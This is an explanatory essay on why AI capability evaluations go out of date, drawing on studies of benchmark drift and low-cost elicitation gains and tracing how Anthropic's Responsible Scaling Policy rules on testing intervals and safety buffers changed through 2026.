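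A result can go out of date even if nobody replaces the model, because the work the model has to do changes. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this with 19 publicly available models and 12 datasets of dated items on subjects such as medicine, finance, law, patents and software security. They used each model's score on items from one year to predict its score on items from a later year.

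The prediction error grew steadily as the gap between the years widened from one to eight. Monthly scores showed the same pattern, and they did not suddenly stop being useful at any age. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that adds new problems over time, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the earlier score was twelve months old instead of one.

Most benchmarks average scores over all their questions, whatever their date, which hides the decline on newer questions. Suppose a model scores 80%, 77%, 74% and 71% on questions from four successive years, and 68% on questions from the fifth. As a forecast for the fifth year, the four-year average of 75.5% is 7.5 points too high, while the fourth year's score is only 3 points too high. In the real data, using only the latest year's score instead of the average cut the typical error by about a third.

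Scores can rise or fall on newer material. When Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, both did worse on newer papers when predicting scientific citations, but better on newer articles when answering questions about the news. A forecaster needs scores from several dates to know whether results on a particular test are rising or falling.

A detailed study goes out of date partly because text changes over time. Thomas and colleagues trained small models on web text from single years and found that each predicted text from nearby years best. The models also did worse on text from after their training year than on text from before it, which is a problem because people use a model after it is trained.

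Every prediction in the study is about how the same model performs on newer data, so the error rates don't measure how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results predict those of Claude Opus 4.6. They do mean that an institute that waited for models to stop improving before assessing them would still have to repeat its tests, because the tasks would keep changing.

### A sixfold buffer

AI companies have had to decide how long they can rely on a safety test. Anthropic published the first policy for this in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. The policies name dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards each level requires. A company therefore needs to notice when a model is approaching one of these levels.

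Anthropic's original rule, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computation, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Effective computation accounts for better algorithms, so three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, which need little extra computation.

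Anthropic also wanted a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning by the time a model's effective computation reached a sixth of the dangerous level. With a new test after each fourfold increase, a model just outside the buffer at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next.

### How much better elicitation can add

That spare factor is small compared with what people can gain from improving a finished model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures each gain as the increase in training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount. If a model trained with computation C does as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

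One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the far larger GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training computation, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. The improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying the model's training computation by more than 20, while the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the improvements they surveyed were equivalent to multiplying training computation by more than 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

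The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, so many of their figures are only lower limits. Most improvements also help with only some tasks. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. It is unclear how far the gains from several improvements add up, or whether they stay the same for larger models. But large gains without retraining were still possible after 2023. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

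Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer: a developer would add safeguards before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. The size of the buffer depends on how quickly the ability grows with computation. Suppose a dangerous ability rises by one logit per doubling of computation, much as GPT-3's addition did with model size, and the developer wants safeguards in place before a model succeeds half the time.

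| Allowance for better elicitation | Success rate at which to act | Chance of solving 0 of 50 tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Practically zero |
| Fivefold | 9% | 1% |
| Twentyfold | 1.3% | 52% |

With a fivefold allowance, the model will almost certainly succeed at some tasks in a 50-task test by the time the developer has to act. With a twentyfold allowance, it will more often than not fail every task, so the developer would have to rely on partial progress or on results from easier versions of the tasks.

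Davidson and colleagues add that these improvements cost so little that many people can make them. Once a model is public, its developer may not be the first to find out what it can do.

### How Anthropic's rule changed

In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also reviews its first year under the original rule. It finished its latest tests three days late, using the extra time to improve elicitation. Some tests still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers. The tests in one subject were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic conceded that its methods could not confidently predict one.

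In October 2024 Anthropic therefore loosened the rule. It now required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computation or after six months, instead of three, of other improvements. Anthropic argued that the change would prevent rushed, lower-quality work. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls the new rule weaker. Both can be right, because a better test every six months may still miss a rapid gain in between.

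Anthropic also judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low. One of its employees wrote more precisely, in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that the tests had underestimated the models significantly, but that the models were so far below the dangerous levels that better elicitation was unlikely to bring them to those levels. A wide margin can therefore make up for a poor test, but only until models get close to the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was becoming hard to be confident that its models had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

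By then Anthropic no longer defined the margin with a number. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow.

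Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer ties the timing of assessments to a multiple of computation. It requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

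The information in each report can be up to 30 days old at publication. With six months between reports, a reader may be relying on information that is seven months old. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the time horizon of the best models grows almost fourfold in seven months. From 2019 to 2025, it took six months to grow about 1.8-fold, which now takes three. An interval between reports that was short enough in 2024 can therefore be too long two years later. New models kept overtaking AISI's cyber estimates, which suggests that nobody can fix the right interval far in advance.

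The separate analyses are meant to fill these gaps, but they depend on Anthropic's own judgement that a model is significantly more capable. A threshold set as a multiple of raw computation would leave less room for judgement, but it would have missed much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which METR does not attribute to faster growth in training computation. A threshold based on effective computation would account for better algorithms, but Anthropic would have to estimate how much its algorithms had improved, and outsiders can't easily check that either.
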